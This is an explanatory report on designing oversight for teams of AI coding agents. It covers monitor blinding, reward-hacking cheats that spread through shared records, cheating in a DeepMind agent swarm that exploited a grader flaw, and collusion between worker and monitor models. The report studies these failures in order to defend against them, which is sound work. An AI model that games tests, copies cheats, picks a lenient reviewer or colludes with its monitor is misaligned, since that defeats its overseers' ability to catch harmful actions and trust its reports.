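A developer also can't assume that every monitor reacts the same way. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models judge the same answers with and without other people's supposed views of the question. Adding these views raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. Averaging across judges could hide such effects, so Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting each judge separately.

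*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that a cascade needs a feedback loop, in which judgments shaped by earlier ones shape later ones. A single reviewer who sees one earlier verdict can therefore be biased without starting a cascade. The risk of a cascade is greater in an architecture that adds every verdict to a shared record.

### Blinded and unblinded readings of mammograms

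Breast screening provides evidence from real decisions, because the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion in some programmes but not in others. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares the two arrangements using records of 1.12 million women in England, where arbitration settled disagreements about whether to recall a woman for further tests.

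When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding that opinion made no difference. Seeing the first opinion therefore influenced second readers mainly towards recall, which let some doubtful recalls bypass arbitration. Of the women recalled after blinded reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% after unblinded reading.

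In the Dutch programme that Cooper and colleagues use for comparison, either reader could recall a woman alone. This was an any-flag rule, and blinding had a different effect:

| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| England (arbitration), miss rate | 17.6% | 17.4% |
| England (arbitration), false-alarm rate | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Netherlands (any-flag rule), miss rate | 16.9% | 24.5% |
| Netherlands (any-flag rule), false-alarm rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |

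In the Netherlands, the second reader could change the outcome only for scans that the first reader had passed. The unblinded programme missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, probably because second readers who knew the first reader had passed a scan were less willing to overrule that verdict. In England, blinding slightly reduced false alarms and made no clear difference to misses. So the value of hiding a verdict depends on how the architecture combines verdicts.

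The Dutch comparison is stronger because the programme switched between the two arrangements every month, whereas most English centres used only one. First readers in England also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though first readers do not see the second reader's opinion under either arrangement. Differences between centres may therefore explain part of the English result.

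*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures the extra cancers and false alarms that result from adding a blinded second reader under an any-flag rule. Among about 99,000 scans, the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, so there were between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer found.

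Readers also differ in how much they influence others. In Scottish breast screening, second readers start out blinded to the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The records did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and pairs who agreed more did not detect measurably fewer cancers.

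### Independent and primed checks of medication

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, both nurses check the order and the dose without telling each other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as the name of the drug.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations at a children's hospital in Sydney whose written policy required double-checks to be independent. Nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, did not significantly reduce errors. There were about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one.

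Too few of the observed checks were independent to show whether independent checks work. Earlier research seldom settled the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. In a more recent randomized simulation with 82 nurses, independent pairs caught 77.7% of planted errors, compared with 66.3% for single nurses. Only experienced nurses showed the gain, and double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of drugs.

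A developer can keep a monitor's check independent by leaving the earlier verdict out of its input, whereas a hospital has to persuade busy nurses to check independently. Escalation makes independence harder to maintain, because a reviewer who receives only flagged commands knows that someone has flagged them. The developer can weaken that cue by adding some unflagged commands to the queue.

### When shared information helps

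Reviewers usually judge better when they have facts about the case. Guerra and colleagues found that judges rated known-correct answers highly 97.5% of the time when they could see the official answer, and 73.3% of the time when they could not. A monitor has no official answer for a command, but the user's instructions serve a similar purpose. More material does not always help, though, since Alharbi's reviewers gave higher scores and found fewer planted errors when they received a paper's figures along with its text.

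Seeing an earlier verdict helps a reviewer if it comes from a much better judge. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the next is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the better reviewer is right 79% of the time, so the weaker one should defer. The weaker reviewer then adds nothing to the decision but may learn from the better one's verdict, which is why de Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers.

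Reviewers can also avoid cascades by sharing their evidence instead of their verdicts. If each of the fifteen reviewers in the example recorded which way their private evidence pointed, the last one could count the records and be wrong only 5% of the time. AI monitors could do this by each recording a suspicion score before reading the other monitors' scores.

Sharing verdicts only after each reviewer has given one also helps. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends this order for nurses, and arbitration in English breast screening works similarly when the second reader is blinded. For a coding agent, software could store both monitors' verdicts and then pass them, with the evidence, to an arbiter in a fresh conversation. Asking one of the monitors to reconsider in its original conversation would be riskier, because it might favour its own earlier verdict as models favour their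 own code. Blinding need not add much arbitration. In the English data, Cooper and colleagues found that readers disagreed on 3.57% of scans when the second reader was blinded and 3.37% when not, a difference of two scans in a thousand.

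## Records and messages shared among the agents under review

Even when a developer keeps the monitors' verdicts separate, the coding agents under review may read one another's work. Teams of such agents usually share a code repository, and often a chat or a memory file too. These links are part of the oversight architecture for two reasons. A violation that one agent leaves in a shared record can reach other agents before any reviewer removes it. The agents also see the reviewers' verdicts in the record and learn from them what the reviewers accept. The developer may not know about every link. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated through channels the company had not intended, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

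### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. The study counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

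Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna agents. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. Telling agents what the checks measure can therefore encourage cheating before any agent has seen another cheat.

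In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. These cheats arose on their own, though, and probably on the problems where cheating was most tempting, which would exaggerate the gap. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by deciding how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

| Share of agents who cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
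|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Other experiments rank the developers' models differently. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat and gave the code these models wrote to other agents as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received the test results, it then cheated on up to 30% of those tasks. A developer therefore has to test its agents in the arrangement where they will work, including the feedback they will get.

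### When verdicts reach the workers

Vaid also showed agents identical cheats and changed only how the record described them. Agents copied a cheat most often when the record marked it as accepted. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives later agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejection removes the permission while the method remains visible.

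Software assigned those labels automatically. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats then appeared in the record, nearly all marked as rejected. Of the 172 workers who saw them, 59 cheated.

This reviewer missed only 0.6% of harmful actions, but the record increased the number of harmful actions it faced. If 1,000 agents worked alone and 7% cheated, the reviewer would face 70 cheats and let through 0.4 on average. If 34% cheated after reading the record, it would face about 340 and let through 2, five times as many at the same miss rate. The two cheating rates come from different experiments, so the factor of five is only a rough guide. A control experiment on a team of agents needs to count harmful actions as well as measure the share that reviewers miss.

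News that a peer was punished can also deter agents from breaking rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend suppliers under an environmental rule that made the legal choice nearly twice as expensive. Under weak enforcement, telling the models that a peer company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was significant in only two models.

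The penalty notice worked much better here than in Vaid's experiment, perhaps because the agents learned nothing new from it. They already knew how to buy from the cheaper supplier, whereas Vaid's agents read the notice next to working code for the cheat. A developer could try telling workers that reviewers had caught and penalized a violation without showing them the violation. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

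### Whether a violation grows or dies out

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

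Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours. A lower rate in clusters makes sense, because a cheat there keeps reaching agents who have already seen it. But the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference, so the result is not a good reason for a developer to prefer clusters.

In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record, so some of the cheating may not have come from copying. The spread of cheating also evidently depends a great deal on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

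Hu and colleagues derive a condition that explains part of this dependence. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it submits a successful cheat when exactly one of the k is a cheat, and let u be the chance that it passes honestly when none is. While cheats are still rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing work by about

R = kθ / u.

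With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, so the cheats die out. If agents solve only 30% honestly, R is 1.67 and the cheats multiply, because there is less honest work to dilute them. The experiments fit this pattern. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains of agents after the original cheat had left. In one series of Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, cheating grew and the justifications in the code became more persuasive.

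Reviewers can change R by controlling what enters the record. If they admit a share m of the cheats and wrongly keep out a share f of the honest work, R is multiplied by m / (1 − f). The single reviewer from the worked case, with 20% misses and 5% false alarms, would reduce an R of 1.67 to 0.35. False alarms raise R because they remove honest work that dilutes the cheats. Hu and colleagues found that every AI verifier they tested reduced the cheats a team delivered, but that even the best rejected some genuine solutions.

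The speed of review matters too. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from epidemiology in which a violation can keep spreading if each affected agent passes it to more than one other agent before someone corrects or isolates it. Suppose an affected agent reaches four others an hour and 30% of them adopt the violation. If reviewers stop an affected agent after half an hour on average, it converts 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 others, and a typical outbreak ends after two or three agents. If they take two hours, it converts 2.4, and the outbreak grows. Wu and colleagues have not measured these rates in a real deployment. When agents share a record, stopping an affected agent is not enough, because the others can still read its work until someone removes it.

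### Warnings and objections from other agents

Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by warning their teammates. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, and 30% when they posted nothing. In small teams with an unlabelled record, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two.

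The effect of a warning depended heavily on where and when it appeared. A message in the team chat reduced copying, but a note in the record beside an honest agent's code barely changed it: 78 of 84 agents copied, compared with 81 without the note. A warning in the chat held cheating to 20% when the cheat carried no label, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning once the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work, and having the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

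Warnings from the developer may work better still. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread because agents who adopt them pass them on, such as a campaign for whale welfare. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. Such a warning might work less well against Vaid's cheat, which was the only way to pass the tests, because adopting one of these ideas does not help an agent finish its task. The ideas also spread less when the first agent could message only one other, although the researchers had optimized them for a team where every agent could message every other.

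In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described a group of agents in which many objected to cheating but none could enforce the rules against it. The study, *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues), gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. When the grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into a shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the grader, others learned of it from the library, and within half an hour the grader had accepted false solutions to the remaining 34.

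Only 14 of the agents cheated, but each problem closed after its first accepted solution, so a small minority could use up the whole set. Another 62 never noticed the cheating. The remaining 24 objected, and some of them audited the library, posted warnings, called for a boycott or asked the organizers to cancel the cheaters' credit. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over. As Vaid notes, they lacked the tools to stop the spread. Some agents who had at first refused to cheat changed their minds after seeing others go unpunished.

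Response time would have been a problem even if a human had been reading the complaints. In March 2026, OpenAI's internal monitor could take 30 minutes after a session ended to report on it. The cheats had used up every remaining problem in that amount of time.

Letting objectors remove work from the library is a risky fix in a control experiment because the objectors are themselves untrusted. If each of 100 agents had a veto, the team would be under an any-flag rule with 100 reviewers, and a hostile agent could block honest work. It is safer to escalate objections and hold back the disputed work until a trusted reviewer has looked at it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) offers some support for this. Giving coding agents a way to report problems, together with a policy against cheating, reduced cheating and led them to detect more faulty tests.

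### What separation costs

Cutting the links altogether would stop a cheat from spreading through them, but it would also block useful information. In the DeepMind study, the objectors discovered the cheat through the same library that spread it.

Replacing shared notes with private ones reduces success most when agents depend on one another's results. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded on 49 of 50 such tasks with a shared store of notes and on none with private stores. In a second implementation of the experiment, the counts were 47 and none. Private stores could hardly reduce the success of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, which succeeded at most once in 50 attempts even with a shared store because they rarely wrote the notes their partners needed.

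Keeping agents separate reduces performance less when the work divides into independent pieces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching 15 software projects for security flaws. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. The separate agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the team's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used similar amounts of computing per flaw. They had only 12 finds in common, so a developer who used only one method would miss flaws that the other finds.

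Splitting the facts needed for a single decision among several agents does more damage, and letting them discuss the decision may not repair it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice to make. The facts they all held favoured the wrong option, and the facts each held privately favoured the right one. After discussion, groups using most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while groups using Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

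Hiding only rejected work, as a compromise, would have left only the cheats visible in Vaid's experiments and removed any sign that the test was faulty. Every honest solution failed that test, so the automatic labels marked honest work as rejected and cheats as accepted. Before using this compromise, reviewers would have to distinguish work that broke the rules from work that merely failed.

Agents can also learn from their teammates' failed work. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system for teams of search agents, keeps a shared record of failures, including rejected claims, so that agents do not repeat searches that others have exhausted. Each entry gives the type of failure and suggests what to do instead. A coding team could use similar entries to share the lesson of a rejected submission without sharing its code. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes one search in which notes on ruled-out directions helped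 an agent reach the right answer, but also another in which shared notes misled an agent into settling on an answer that violated the question's explicit conditions.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) found a similar tradeoff in earlier work on filtering. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, they tested defences against malicious instructions passing between agents, using models that are now old. The defences reduced the spread of these instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

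A developer can also separate agents in time by replacing them between tasks. In one of Vaid's tests, agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes carried over much less of the cheating than the full conversation did, while still giving the new agent an account of the earlier work.

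## Separation of duties and collusion

In the shared-record experiments, agents copied a cheat without any agreement between them. Collusion is deliberate cooperation between parties that the architecture relies on to check one another, as when a monitor recognizes a harmful command and lets it through on purpose. A model that is unintentionally lenient toward its own work also lets commands through, but that is an error rather than collusion. The traditional defence is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Its strength depends on how many parties must cooperate for a violation to succeed and how hard it is to get them to do so.

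### Who has to cooperate

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends locks that need two keys. If different people, organizations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. A violation requires both key holders to cooperate, or one to steal the other's key or trick the other into using it.

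*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) takes separation of duties from bookkeeping. A company that buys goods authorizes an order, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorizes the payment. An employee who did all four could pay a company that does not exist, and the books would still balance. If a different employee does each step, a fake purchase requires collusion, but two of the four can be enough. Suppose the employee who authorizes orders approves a fake one and has an outside accomplice send an invoice. If the employee who records deliveries falsely records that the goods arrived, the order, delivery record and invoice all match, and the other two employees process the payment without knowing about the fraud.

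Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that anyone who may create or certify a procedure may not run it on real data. Under this rule, a coding agent could not edit its monitor's instructions. They also suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that people who plan to collude are assigned together only by chance. Suppose one employee in twenty would join a fraud. A fraudster who can choose a partner needs to know only one such colleague. If the company assigns partners at random, the fraudster has a 95% chance of getting someone unwilling, who might report the approach.

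The US standards agency NIST includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and its August 2025 update lists no change to it. AC-5 requires an organization to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights accordingly. In its discussion of the control, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST adds that the staff who administer access rights should not also administer audits. That way, someone who grants an improper right needs an accomplice to hide the record of it. NIST also advises organizations to consider all their systems together, because a violation can span several of them. For example, a coding agent with harmless permissions in each of two systems might be able to complete a sensitive task by combining them.

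The stated purpose of AC-5 is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* describes a related control that requires two authorized people to approve certain commands. The control suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and it tells organizations to consider the risk of delay where they need an immediate response.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. This two-person rule does not divide the task, so one person may do all the work while the other watches. A violation therefore requires one person to act and the other to let it happen, through complicity or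 inattention.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires team members to take immediate steps to stop an unauthorized act. This resembles an any-flag rule, except that the second person has to intervene physically. The unit also has to report a violation if one person was alone with a weapon and could have tampered with it, even if nothing happened.

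Several provisions restrict who can pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls entry to an area cannot form one with people inside it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars from these teams anyone with access to secret information on how to bypass a weapon's safeguards. An AI developer could apply the same principle by denying a coding agent access to information about its monitor's known weaknesses. The two-person rule does not limit an authorized order. The same instruction makes the President the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, so the rule guards only against people lower in the chain of command.

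### Why a worker would pay a supervisor to stay silent

These rules all assume that accomplices are hard to recruit. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) examines the case where the worker can pay an accomplice.

In the model, a principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to produce something and a supervisor to report on the agent's working conditions. The principal sees the output but not how hard the agent worked. When conditions are good, the agent can produce a modest amount with little effort and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide it but cannot forge it. If the proof shows that conditions were good, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it, because the agent could no longer use bad conditions as an excuse if the principal saw it. If the proof shows that conditions were bad, the agent wants the supervisor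 to report it.

To prevent the bribe, the principal has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the largest bribe the agent would pay. A simplified version of the condition also allows for penalties. Let G be what the agent gains from silence, and t the share of a secret payment's value that reaches the supervisor. Let w be the supervisor's reward for reporting, q the chance that someone rechecks the case after a silence, and F the supervisor's fine if the recheck exposes it. If the recheck also takes the gain away from the agent, the agent will pay at most (1 − q)G, and bribery fails when

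w + qF ≥ t(1 − q)G.

For example, suppose an inspector finds proof that a contractor has overcharged a client by $10,000. Secret payments lose a fifth of their value before reaching the recipient, so t is 0.8.

| Chance of a recheck | Inspector's fine | Smallest reward that prevents the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $8,000 |
| 25% | None | $6,000 |
| 25% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 25% | $24,000 | $0 |

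Punishing the contractor more severely makes the inspector easier to corrupt. If exposure costs the contractor a $5,000 fine as well as the $10,000, silence is worth $15,000 to the contractor, and without rechecks the inspector's reward has to rise from $8,000 to $12,000. The client can afford this if it collects the fine. In Tirole's own model, preventing collusion is costly because the supervisor dislikes risk, and a reward paid only when the supervisor happens to find proof makes the supervisor's income uncertain.

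*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies a related principal–agent model to AI agents that respond to rewards and penalties. In the model, the supervisory agent has to use resources to learn what the workers produced, so the designer has to reward it for checking. Whether a real monitor would respond to such rewards in the same way would have to be tested.

Three parts of Tirole's analysis apply even to an AI monitor that cannot be bribed. A colluding monitor fails to report bad commands, so a developer should recheck the commands it passed as well as those it flagged. Whoever rechecks them, whether a person or a model, must not be part of the collusion. Rewarding a supervisor for reports works only if it cannot forge evidence, since a monitor rewarded for every flag could collect more rewards by flagging harmless commands.

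The price of silence is harder to apply to AI models. A monitor that shares the agent's goal gains from the harmful outcome itself, by an amount V. It stays silent without payment when (1 − q)V is greater than w + qF. With the 25% recheck, $20,000 fine and $1,000 reward from the example, any V above $8,000 is enough. A developer cannot look up V for an AI model, or be sure that the model values any reward the developer offers. Two models with the same goal also need no bargain, so they don't have to trust each other to keep one that no court will enforce, as human conspirators do.

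### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Auditors therefore had a reason to hide violations even without a bribe.

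In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half came under new rules. For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians rechecked about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59% did. If we treat the auditors as monitors, they missed at least 88% of the violations. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that reduction came from the largest polluters.

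Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors cannot explain the result. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, a new source for the fee, rechecks and accuracy pay together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. In Tirole's terms, the first two removed the factory's means of rewarding silence, and the other two made honesty more rewarding for the auditor.

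An AI developer could accidentally reproduce the old Gujarat system. If a coding agent can start a subagent to check its work, choose among several monitors, or resubmit a command until one approves it, the agent is choosing its auditor. Software that the agent cannot influence should assign the reviewer.

### Government audits and village meetings in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. It compared monitoring by outside auditors with monitoring by people who had a stake in the project. In some villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% and told the villagers in advance. In others, it invited villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the spending, and in some of these it also handed out anonymous comment forms.

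To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the total with the official accounts. Without extra audits, a little over a quarter of the spending was missing. The audits reduced that share by about eight percentage points, while the meetings and forms made little difference on average.

Villagers' participation reduced the theft of wages, which individual workers had a reason to claim, but not the theft of materials, where the loss was spread over everyone. Comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when village officials could control who received them. Community monitoring therefore failed where nobody had enough to gain from speaking up, or where the people being monitored controlled who could comment.

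Much of the money still disappeared under certain audits, and village officials gave more project jobs to their relatives. Tighter review of one form of corruption apparently moved some of it into another that the auditors did not penalize. The experiment compares outside authority with local participation and does not test whether auditors colluded with officials. For a team of AI agents, it suggests that asking workers to report one another is a weak substitute for a reviewer with its own evidence and authority. (Inspections that officials cannot predict raise a separate question.)

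### When two people are more corrupt than one

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora 2011) found that pairs who had to decide jointly behaved more corruptly than individuals in a standard laboratory corruption game. Requiring a second signature is supposed to help because the second person might refuse. In the messages the pairs exchanged, however, the wish to earn more dominated, which suggests why they were more corrupt.

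In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), one player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a second player, who then rolled and reported too. If the reports matched, each player earned the number reported. The second player could prevent a dishonest gain by reporting truthfully, but pairs reported 48% more matches than individuals who rolled and reported alone. Giving the two players different payoffs reduced the most blatant lying.

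Both experiments used small stakes and students or other volunteers, with no career or prison sentence at risk, so they do not show that two-person rules usually backfire. But they identify a condition for such rules to work, which is that the second person must not profit from the violation. Nuclear teams meet that condition better because their members have passed reliability screening, have an explicit duty to stop each other, and face punishment under military law if they don't. Schickora's pairs also discussed their decision before making it, which gave each person a chance to persuade the other. Two monitors that exchange messages before voting have the same chance.

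### Peer oversight among factories

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, start with the whole process and work out how to distribute the decisions, whereas separation of duties usually starts with a list of roles.

The example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory can reach two of the lakes and must dump one portion of pollutant into one of them. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump there. The factories act in a fixed order. AI agents decide where each portion goes, and they can see all the earlier decisions.

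Mohsen and Naumov call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm whatever the others did. A process has *peer k-oversight* if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. If one agent controls all six factories, the process has peer 1-oversight, because that agent could always have spread the pollutant evenly.

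The company in the example then divides the factories among three agents, so that each controls one of the first three and one of the last three. After three dumps, either every lake holds one portion and no lake can reach four portions, or one lake holds two. Two of the remaining factories can dump into that lake, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by dumping elsewhere, so both are responsible if the fish die.

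Two agents can provide the same protection. Suppose Pink controls the first three factories and Purple the last three. If Pink puts one portion in each lake, Purple can add at most two to any of them, and all the fish survive. Purple can guarantee the same by spreading its three portions evenly, so fish die only if neither agent spreads its portions evenly.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, if any division of the decisions gives k-oversight, some division among exactly k agents does too. They assign each point in the process an "irrecoverability index", which is 0 where harm is already inevitable, 1 where one more wrong decision can make it inevitable, and so on. A single decision can lower the index by at most one. If agent 1 makes every decision at index 1, agent 2 every decision at index 2, and so on up to k, the index cannot fall from k to 0 unless each agent makes a wrong decision.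 A computer can efficiently find such a division or establish that none exists.

Applying this method to the six factories gives three-oversight, which is better than either division above. The first agent decides while each lake can still receive one portion. If it fails, one lake will hold two portions, and the second agent takes over and can send the next portion elsewhere. If that agent also fails, the lake holds three, and the third agent can divert the last portion. This division is better because it assigns decisions by how close the process is to harm, instead of giving each agent its own factories.

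The theorem works by reassigning existing decisions, so it cannot help if one decision is enough to cause harm. If a coding agent can delete a database with a single unreviewed command, dividing decisions as in the six-factory case would not protect the database. The developer first has to add a step where someone else can block the command. If one monitor can block it, both the agent and the monitor could have prevented the deletion, which gives two-oversight. With three monitors under an any-flag rule, the process has four-oversight.

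k-oversight greatly understates the protection that a majority rule gives. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who all vote to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, so none is responsible under Mohsen and Naumov's definition. Similarly, if three monitors vote by majority and all pass a coding agent's harmful command, only the agent could have prevented the harm alone, so the process has just one-oversight. Yet the agent and at least two monitors had to fail for the harm to occur. High k-oversight guarantees that several parties have to fail, but several may have to fail even when k-oversight is low.

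Mohsen and Naumov suggest that (k + 1)-oversight defends against k colluding rogue agents, since at least one responsible agent is then outside the colluding group. This prevents harm only if that agent knows what is happening and acts on it. In the model, every agent knows the current state and which outcomes are harmful. A real monitor can have the power to stop a command and still miss the danger, so k-oversight cannot replace a measured miss rate. It also does not account for false alarms.

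The definition counts distinct agents regardless of how similar they are. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being rogue, and harm requires every agent to be rogue. The middle column below assumes that each agent is rogue independently of the others. In the last column, a flaw in shared training has a 0.1% chance of making all of them rogue, and otherwise each has about a 0.9% chance of being rogue independently.

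| Agents that must all be rogue | Independent agents | Agents with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

With the shared flaw, the second agent reduces the risk by a factor of about nine, and the third hardly reduces it further. If Pink and Purple are copies of one model and the only danger is a flaw from training, they protect the fish no better than one agent controlling all six factories.

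### Copies of one model as worker and reviewer

A developer might still want to use a copy of the coding agent as a reviewer, because the best model for writing code is often also the best at understanding it. Saltzer and Schroeder's three dangers (accident, deception and breach of trust) help show what the copy can and cannot do.

A reviewer that is a copy of the worker may catch a mistake that the worker made by chance, although the two also share many mistakes. A misleading document that fools the worker will probably fool the reviewer too if both read it. Keeping the document from the reviewer may prevent this, if the reviewer can judge the command without it. A developer cannot rely on a copy to protect against a breach of trust that comes from training.

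Random assignment and rotation lose their value too. They protect a bank because a dishonest clerk cannot tell who else is dishonest and takes a risk by asking. Rotating among copies of the same model always produces a partner with the same dispositions. If each copy can predict what the other would do, the worker can propose a harmful command and the reviewer can approve it without the two communicating. Cutting off communication between them is still worthwhile because it makes complicated plans harder to coordinate. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information, which for two copies would include a memory file or a comment field.

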